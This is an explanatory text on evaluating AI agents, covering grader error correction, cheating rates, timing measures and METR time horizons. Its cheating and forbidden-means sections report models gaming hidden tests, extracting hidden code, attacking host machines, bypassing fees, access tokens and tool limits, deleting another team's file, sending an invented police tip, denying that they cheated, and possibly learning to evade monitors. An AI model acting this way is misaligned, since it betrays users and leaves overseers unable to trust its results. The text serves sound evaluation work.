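Model judges fail in some of the same ways as programs. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge accepted an empty reply as correct whenever the expected answer was "N/A". This flaw and a related one in text matching raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. WebArena's designers had not measured the judge's accuracy.

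Even a fairly accurate judge can reject most good runs if it has to check many items. The judge that Mercor built for APEX-Agents wrongly rejected 8.0% of the rubric items that agents had met. If an agent met all ten items in a task and the judge's mistakes were independent, the judge would pass the run only 0.92^10 = 43% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous items, so the pass rate is probably higher, but the error rate for single items still understates the rate of false failures under pass/fail scoring.

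Models can also help check the graders. For its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had AI agents investigate suspicious tasks by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Engineers reviewed the same tasks in parallel. The agent-assisted review marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249. Their views on what was wrong overlapped in 74% of cases. The agents were worst at noticing tests that checked too little and so let false passes through.

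### Correcting the rate

An evaluator can correct the completion rate for the grader's mistakes if they know its sensitivity, the share of successful runs it passes, and its specificity, the share of failed runs it marks as failed. To estimate both, experts grade a random sample of runs by hand, and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the grader's.

If p is the true completion rate, the grader's passes are made up of the successful runs that it recognises and the failed runs that it lets through:

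observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 gives a completion rate of 70%, the true rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. The correction is small because the false passes and false failures partly cancel out.

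The same grader is much less accurate for a weak agent. An agent that truly completes 10% of its runs would have an observed completion rate of 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 27.5%. About two-thirds of its passes would be false, compared with a tenth for the stronger agent. An agent that never succeeded would score 20%. A grader that seems adequate on easy tasks can therefore be useless on hard ones, where fewer runs succeed.

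The grader's errors also make agents look more alike. Here they multiply the true difference by 0.75, so a difference of 10 percentage points appears as 7.5. The errors won't change which of two agents ranks higher if they occur at the same rates for both. But an agent that writes more convincing reports, or tailors its work to the tests, will get more false passes, so it is safer to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each agent.

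These estimates have errors of their own. Suppose the specificity of 0.80 comes from 50 failed runs, of which the grader passed ten. Its 95% confidence interval is then 0.69 to 0.91. Over that range, an observed rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate between 61% and 71%. For an observed rate of 27.5%, the lower end is below zero, which is impossible, and the upper end is 22%. The experts' verdicts aren't perfect either, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the repairs that their own projects had accepted.

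### Cheating

An agent cheats when it raises its score by exploiting the test or breaking the task's rules instead of doing the task. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Cheating produces false passes, but evaluators can't treat them as random grader errors, because their number depends on how hard the agent looks for loopholes.

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which cheating made the main result almost impossible to interpret. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has an even chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

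METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these runs.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
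|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding these runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

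METR wrote that it does "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

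Other tests give very different cheating rates. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a cheating benchmark with results for 20 models. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a cheat in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

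That agent freed up the space, so a grader that measured free space would have passed it. Gray Swan counts the run as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary. Its cheating rates therefore cover more than attacks on the test itself, and a company that builds its scenarios differently would get different numbers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked cheated. In its cybersecurity tests, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Agents broke the rules by, for example, searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine they were running on. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude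 Opus 4.7. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol to be the worst cheat it had tested, but here it cheated no more often than the older GPT-5.4, so a model's cheating rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

AISI counts attempts to cheat, many of which may not help the agent. To measure how much cheating inflates a completion rate, an evaluator has to count the passes that involved it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Removing the passes obtained by cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The two results aren't directly comparable, because NIST's is based on all logs and Kouremetis's on passes. Even so, a low rate of detected cheating may only mean that the search wasn't very careful.

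### Forbidden means and presumed success

An agent may also do what the user asked by means it had no right to use. The agent that rebooks the cancelled flight could get a seat by falsely telling the airline that the traveller has a medical emergency. The reservation would be real, and a grader that checked the airline's records would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also got at data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*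 (2026) reports that one of the submissions was an invented tip to the police.

Anthropic describes the impact of these cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than earlier incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. They are a problem for completion rates because getting round a restriction can make success more likely. If the task is to collect figures that sit behind a fee, an agent that gets around the fee will pass and one that stops there will fail, so a developer who picked the agent with the higher rate would pick the one that breaks rules.

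To avoid this, the evaluator can make the restrictions part of the success condition. Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders also check the parts of a system that the agent had no reason to change, which would reveal a deleted file or an extra booking. But a grader that inspects only the test system can't detect a form sent to someone else's website or data that the agent read without permission, so the evaluator needs the run log to find those.

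Even rare harmful actions can matter more than their effect on the completion rate suggests. Transformer reports that OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its own employees. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples is uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Marking those runs as failures would lower the completion rate by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but a single leak of customer data could cost a company more than the other 399 tasks had saved it.

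In customer service, the evaluator often doesn't know whether the agent reached the goal. A customer asks about a missing refund, the agent answers, and the customer never writes again. The customer may have received the refund, given up or phoned the company instead. If the company still counts the conversation as resolved, it is recording a presumed resolution.

Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 250 customers confirm that the agent solved their problem, 450 stop replying and 300 ask for a person. A company that counts silence as success would report a resolution rate of 70%, and one that requires confirmation would report 25%. The first figure is probably too high and the second too low. A better method is to check a random sample of the silent conversations. If 60 of 100 sampled customers got what they needed, the estimated rate is (250 + 0.60 × 450) / 1,000, or 52%, with a 95% confidence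 interval of about 48% to 56%.

A company can check whether a customer got a refund because refunds leave a record. If the customer wanted an explanation, the company would have to ask whether it helped, and many customers won't answer. If silence counts as success, a company could raise its resolution rate by making the agent more tedious to deal with, or by hiding the option to speak to a person. If it also charges its clients for each resolved conversation, it has a financial reason not to look into those where the customer stopped replying.

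### Ways to check a score

The easiest check is to run trivial agents before testing any real ones. An agent that does nothing, one that lists every possible answer and one that overwrites the test files should all score zero. The evaluator should also run a known correct solution to each task. If that solution fails, the task or the grader is broken. Surprisingly good results should be checked too. In CVE-Bench, agents consistently passed one type of attack, and Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could reach the target server by a shortcut inside the test network. After the researchers closed the shortcut, success rates dropped by 10%.

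Testing a benchmark with trivial agents doesn't reveal subtler faults. It would not have exposed the repairs that METR's maintainers rejected, because those came from capable agents and were often nearly right. Testing with known solutions also misses some faults. The original human repair passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified even when those tests would reject every other correct repair. Someone who knows the subject has to read what real agents produce to find these problems.

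Reading the run logs can reveal cheating and forbidden actions, but it takes a lot of work. AISI reviews logs by hand for all the capability results it publishes. An evaluator who can read only a sample may find no cheating even though some occurred. If 5% of passes involved cheating, the chance of finding none in 60 randomly chosen passes would be 0.95^60, or about 5%.

Language models can read far more logs than people can, but they also miss things. AISI tested its monitoring model on known examples of cheating and still treats the model's counts as a minimum. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 logs for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of logs, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned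 481 million logs, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious as those four.

AISI found that asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't work, because models did not reliably admit to it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

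Evaluators should report any cheating they find separately from the completion rate. Kouremetis gives one rate with the cheated passes and one without, and METR's three time horizons serve the same purpose. Readers can then see how much the result depends on how those runs are treated. They still can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded without cheating, so the evaluator should close the loophole and repeat the runs where possible.

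Telling agents not to cheat only partly works. In Kouremetis's study, increasingly strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which a monitor built to catch web searches would miss.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A completion rate measured on single agents may therefore not hold when the same agents work in a team.

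A falling cheating rate is also ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models show far less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

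## How long the agent takes

Anyone who reports a time to completion has to say whether it is elapsed time or working time. For the cancelled flight, the elapsed time was 8 minutes, and the working time, which leaves out the wait for the traveller's approval, was 3 minutes.

### Elapsed, working and summed time

If several agents share a task, the evaluator can also add up their working times to get the summed time. If four agents split a job and all finish after 10 minutes, the elapsed time is 10 minutes and the summed time is 40 minutes.

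On large projects, the agents' summed working time can far exceed the elapsed time. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents over 24 days. If 24 agents had worked without a break, their summed time would have been 576 days, or more than a year and a half. With 50 agents, it would have been over three years. These figures exclude the staff's hours.

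Anthropic needed 11 days for a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also with dozens of agents. That is less than half of Axiom's elapsed time, but the agents didn't necessarily do less than half the work. Comparing the work would require knowing how many agents were active at each moment in both projects.

Evaluators also start and stop the clock at different points. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) times agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It measures from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or hits a limit, excluding machine setup and grading. The times in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, include grading, which would make an agent look slower if the grading tests take long to run.

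### Why the same model can be fast or slow

METR measures the length of an agent's tasks by how long the tasks take people, but it doesn't publish how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's speed varies greatly with its setup and with the inference provider (the company that runs the model on its servers). Providers can also change their speed at any time, so a published figure can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

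Aggarwal and colleagues measured several of these effects by changing one setting at a time on 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The scores in the table include partial credit, and the times are averages over all tasks, including failed ones.

| Model | What changed | Score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | Direct connection to the Codex harness | 61.8% to 75.6% | 74 to 145 |
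| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | Direct connection to the Codex harness | 81.6% to 79.6% | 161 to 325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Low to medium reasoning effort | 33.6% to 57.6% | 492 to 268 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low to medium reasoning effort | 91.6% to 91.6% | 127 to 250 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Normal to fast screenshots | 90.8% to 90.4% | 90 to 99 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Several actions per response to one | 91.6% to 91.6% | 127 to 183 |

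More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash Preview faster but Gemini 3.8 Flash slower. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It averaged 56 model calls per task, compared with 32.5 at medium effort, and the extra calls added more time than the shorter reasoning saved. Gemini 3.8 Flash already did well on these tasks at low effort, so more reasoning only added time. But on a harder set of desktop tasks, the same change raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

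Taking screenshots sooner after each action increased the total time by about a tenth over five repetitions of the test. Normally, the software waits about two seconds after an action before it takes a screenshot. The researchers cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, which reduced the computer's share of the time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the agent then saw the screen before the application had reacted. In one run, it opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it, and asked for another one 5.8 seconds later. The researchers think that current models use short waits poorly, so a future model might benefit from the faster setup.

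### Steps and tokens as substitutes

Because time depends so much on the provider, many researchers count steps or tokens instead. A step is usually one action or one response from the model. Neither count depends on how busy the server was during the test, so the measurement is easier to repeat.

Step counts are hard to compare because harnesses define a step differently. An agent that clicks on a field, types a name and presses Enter has taken three actions, but some harnesses let it send all three in one response. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 19 actions per task, sent in 6 batches. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows every agent 20 steps per task, but one of its four interfaces lets the agent take up to four actions in a step. An agent using that interface can take up to 80 actions before it reaches the limit, compared with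 20 for the others.

Steps also take different amounts of time, so an agent that takes fewer steps can be slower. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Gemini 3.8 Flash took a median of 166 steps in 40 minutes, while Grok 4.6 took 73 steps in 69 minutes. In *WebPageBench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the OpenHands harness was the fastest with each of the three models that ran on it, although its high step count made it the most expensive.

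You can't tell from a high step count whether an agent is working badly or being thorough. GPT-6 Astra reached 95% of Claude Opus 5.5's score on the programming tasks with about a fifth of the steps. Within each model, the correlation between a run's steps and its score was close to zero (between −0.15 and 0.17).

Token counts measure how much text the model produced, including its reasoning. They leave out time spent waiting for tools, and models generate tokens at different speeds. At low effort on the desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced almost the same number (1,579 and 1,564), but Gemini took 127 seconds and Astra took 90. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so equal counts don't always mean equal amounts of text.

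### Comparison with a practised person

Whether 20 steps is a lot depends on the task, so some researchers compare the agent with a person. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), an early example, first examines where two leading desktop agents lost time, and finds that the main bottlenecks were calls to the language model to plan, reflect on progress and judge results. It then compares 16 agents with efficient routes worked out by hand for all 369 OSWorld tasks. Even the best agent needed considerably more steps than a person.

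Researchers proposed grouping actions to reduce the number of model calls, and GPT-6 Astra now does this. Tasks have also become longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the original benchmark, so a delay of a few seconds per step now adds up to many minutes.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, define a step ratio:

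step ratio = steps the agent took / steps a practised person took

If the person needs 12 steps and the agent 18, the ratio is 1.5. The researchers calculate it only for runs in which the agent succeeded. They summarise it as a median and as the shares of successes that stayed within one, two or three times the person's steps. The shares are useful because a median can hide a group of very long runs.

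To provide the human step counts, people attempted 140 tasks on copies of websites for shopping, email, travel booking and similar purposes. Each task had a normal version and one with an added complication, such as a message falsely confirming that a change was saved. After a person tried a task once, the researchers reset the website and the person immediately tried again. The ratio uses the number of steps in this second, practised attempt.

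| Website | Attempt | Passed | Median time | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 76.4% | 75.7 s | 37 |
| Normal | Practised | 80.7% | 32.3 s | 26.5 |
| Altered | First | 66.4% | 82.0 s | 47 |
| Altered | Practised | 75.0% | 39.7 s | 32 |

Practice more than halved the time. Browser events are more detailed than steps, since every keystroke can count as one, but they suggest how much the comparison depends on which attempt is used. On the normal websites, an agent that worked like a first-time user would have a ratio of roughly 37 / 26.5, or 1.4. The first attempt would be a fairer test of skill, because the agents had no memory of earlier attempts, but the practised attempt better shows how much faster the work could go.

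The ratio also depends on which person's steps the agent's are compared with. When other people repeated a sample of the tasks, the median ratio between the two people's event counts was 1.58, and only 29% of pairs were within a factor of 1.25. A small difference between an agent and a single person therefore means little, although an average over many tasks is more reliable.

Among agents that read the page as text, median times ranged from 61 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 692 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures cover a larger set of 519 tasks and include failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the human times. GPT-5.4 mini was the fastest but passed only 24% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 58% and had a median of 189 seconds, but a tenth of its runs took longer than 515 seconds, so the median alone doesn't show how long a user might wait.

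Guan and colleagues found that on very short tasks, such as setting a filter in a table, even the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long as a person. METR has remarked that agents are several times faster than people, but its tasks are mostly programming, where an agent can write in one go what a person would write and revise over an hour. A person can set a filter in seconds, while an agent typically has to look at a new screenshot and call the model again after each click.

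### Runs that are cut off

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times, with a limit of 60 minutes per run. Three runs finish correctly, after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the evaluator stops the other two at 60. The finished runs average 20 minutes, but that leaves out the two slowest runs. The evaluator knows only that each of those would have taken more than 60 minutes.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which treats these patients as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened. For an agent, the event is the end of the task, and the censored cases are the runs that are still going.

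The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs still unfinished at each time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The product has one factor for each time up to t at which a run finished, where d is the number of runs that finished at that time and n is the number still going just before it. In the example, the curve falls to 4/5 at 10 minutes, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 at 20, and to 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5 at 30, where it stays.

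The median is the first time at which the curve is at or below one half, in this case 30 minutes. It doesn't depend on how long the two cut-off runs would have taken. If more than half the runs are cut off, the curve never gets that low, and the evaluator can say only that the median is above the time limit.

The restricted mean is the average time spent within the limit, with each cut-off run counted as 60 minutes:

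(10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 60) / 5 = 36 minutes

The restricted mean is also the area under the curve up to 60 minutes. It is lower than the agent's mean time would be without a limit. With a 30-minute limit, the same agent's restricted mean would be 24 minutes, so two agents' figures are comparable only if they use the same limit.

When every run has the same time limit, simple arithmetic gives the same answer as the curve. The curve is useful when runs stop at different times for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. If the machine had crashed 15 minutes into the 20-minute run, leaving that run out would give a mean of 40 minutes, and counting it as finished at 15 would give 35. The Kaplan–Meier method counts the run as lasting at least 15 minutes and gives 42. It assumes that whether a run is interrupted is unrelated to how much longer it would have taken, which is wrong if an engineer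 stops the runs that look stuck.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies them to a test of patience, in which an agent can claim a reward at any of 20 steps and does better by waiting. Agents that never claim are censored at step 20, and the restricted mean is the average number of steps that all agents waited, up to that limit. The study also models the hazard, the probability that an agent claims at a given step if it hasn't already. For an ordinary task, the hazard of finishing would show how likely an agent still working after 40 minutes is to finish in the next 10.

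### Wrong finishes and easy tasks

So far, every run that finished was correct. If the 10-minute run had produced a wrong answer, it would be a mistake to treat it as censored, even though it did not reach success. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would then be that half of all runs succeed within the hour, when only two of the five did. Censoring the wrong run assumes that it could have carried on and succeeded as often as the others, but it had already ended.

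A wrong finish is a competing outcome, meaning that it rules out a successful one. Statisticians handle this by tracking each kind of ending separately with the Aalen–Johansen estimator. After an hour, 40% of the runs have succeeded, 20% have ended wrongly and 40% are still going. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that the statistics are easier than getting the data, because evaluations seldom record how and when each attempt ended.

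When a run finishes with a wrong result, the average time also depends on what it is used for. The agent still spends an average of 36 minutes on each run, which is the useful figure for planning computer capacity. For someone waiting for a correct result, the wrong run is as useless as the cut-off ones, so it should count as the full 60 minutes, which raises the average to 46 minutes.

Averaging only the successful runs causes another problem when agents succeed on different tasks. In an invented example, agents A and B each try five easy and five hard tasks, with a limit of 60 minutes per task. Agent A runs out of time on every hard task.

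| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each easy task | 5 min, solved | 4 min, solved |
| Time on each hard task | 60 min, not solved | 30 min, solved |
| Average over successes | 5 min | 17 min |
| Average over tasks both solved | 5 min | 4 min |
| Total time per success | 65 min | 17 min |

Agent B is faster on every task, but its average time over successful runs makes it look more than three times slower because that average includes the hard tasks that only B could do. An average over all runs would put B ahead here, but it would also favour an agent that gives up after a minute on anything difficult.

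Comparing only the tasks that both agents solved removes this effect. *Fara-1.5* (2026) makes this comparison for three sizes of a web agent. The smaller models took more steps on average, largely because they failed more often and many failed runs continued to the 100-step limit. However, tasks that every agent can solve tend to be easy, so the comparison may be a poor measure of speed on hard ones.

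Total time per success divides the time spent on all runs by the number of successes, so failures count against the agent. *HyWe* (2026) uses the same idea with actions instead of minutes. Its web agent used 31.8 actions per success on one benchmark, while the browser-only agents it was tested against used at least 61.5. This measure combines speed and reliability, so it should appear next to the completion rate.

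### Choosing the limit

The time limit affects the completion rate as well as the measured time. For the original five runs, the rate is 20% with a limit of 15 minutes, 40% with 25 and 60% with 60. An evaluator can calculate all three rates from the same run logs, as long as the agent wasn't told the limit. An agent told it has only 15 minutes may skip its checks and finish earlier. The logs can't be used to calculate the rate for limits above 60 minutes.

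A higher action limit doesn't always help. Yin and colleagues allowed 40 actions per run, and fewer than 1% of the runs by their six text-reading agents reached that limit. They then allowed 60 actions and more time when repeating 36 failed runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the limit. The agent went past 40 actions in 31 of the repeats, but 28 of the 36 still failed, so in most of them it was evidently stuck rather than slow.

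Evaluators also disagree about how to grade a run that hits the limit. Suppose the agent has made the correct flight reservation but keeps clicking through the airline's website until its time runs out. Yin and colleagues grade the final state of the website, so the run would pass. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to stop by itself, so the run would fail. Grading only the final state measures whether the work got done. Requiring the agent to stop makes more sense if the user has to know when to pick up the phone again, and *ElderBench* tests phone agents on requests from older adults.

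Limits can differ even within one study. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) counts any run that hits a limit as a failure. Every run has a limit of 3,000 seconds, but two of the harnesses also allow 40 rounds, while a third allows 25 steps, a unit specific to that harness. A harness could therefore complete fewer tasks because of its limit, even if it is well designed.

A limit in minutes can also turn a success into a failure when the provider is slow. Yin and colleagues stopped their main agents after 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the model. For two open-weight models, they raised the limit to 40 minutes so that the provider's speed would not determine when a run ended. That is sensible for a study of what a model can do, but a company that needs an answer within 10 minutes should keep the 10-minute limit and test the agent with the provider it plans to use.

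## Task length in human time: the time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a person, not by how long the agent runs. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours.

The time horizon puts very different agents on one scale. On most benchmarks, a model from 2019 would fail every task or a model from 2026 would pass nearly all of them, so completion rates can't measure the gap between them. Human time works as a scale only if each task is a coherent piece of work. METR, which developed the measure, would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system can count as a single long task, since each repair may expose a problem that makes sense only to someone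 who knows what has already been tried.

### How METR measures it

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which tested 13 models on 170 tasks. The shortest task, picking out a particular kind of file from a list of names, took people a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation took them 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took 8 hours.

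The first step is to time people. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and on most of the longer tasks they could earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.33. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. Where METR has no usable human time, its staff estimate one.

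Next, the agent attempts each task about six times (eight in the original study), and each run counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program as fast as possible, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

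Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Related tasks form a family, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

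The curve is easiest to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the 50% horizon is 12 hours, and the natural logarithm of the odds falls by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below 12 hours, or about 2.4 hours, since 2^2.3 is about 5. This slope is realistic for the 2025 results, where 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

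### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that the task requires. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is a continuous version of an agent that has a fixed chance of error at every step. The 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3.9 hours, compared with 2.4 hours in the logistic example.

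| Human time for the task | Success, logistic (slope 0.6) | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 84% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 23% | 6% |

The data so far fit a less steep decline better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.6, an analysis that METR published in March 2026 implies a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.10.

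Part of that difference comes from errors in the human times. If METR has mislabelled some one-hour tasks as four-hour tasks and vice versa, success will appear to depend less on length than it does. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This correction raised the ratio for Opus 4.6 to 0.17. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with task length and includes Ord's model as a special case. After the same correction, this curve gave a ratio of 0.18, which implies that the failure rate drops by about a fifth each time the task length doubles. The Weibull curve predicted results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to about as well as the logistic curve did.

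An agent's failure rate can appear to fall as it works even if it isn't becoming more reliable, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and the longest tasks it passes tend to be the ones that suit it. METR found large differences for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of six runs of every task, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results. A constant failure rate may therefore still describe a single task fairly well, even though it overestimates the 80% horizon for the whole set.

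### From one hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. If that trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and corrected others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but they tended to be lower for older models and higher for newer ones.

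| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. None of the models had changed, so the estimated pace of progress depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

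The best agents soon approached the limits of the new set too. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the exact figure literally, but considered her forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem became severe with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate also depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

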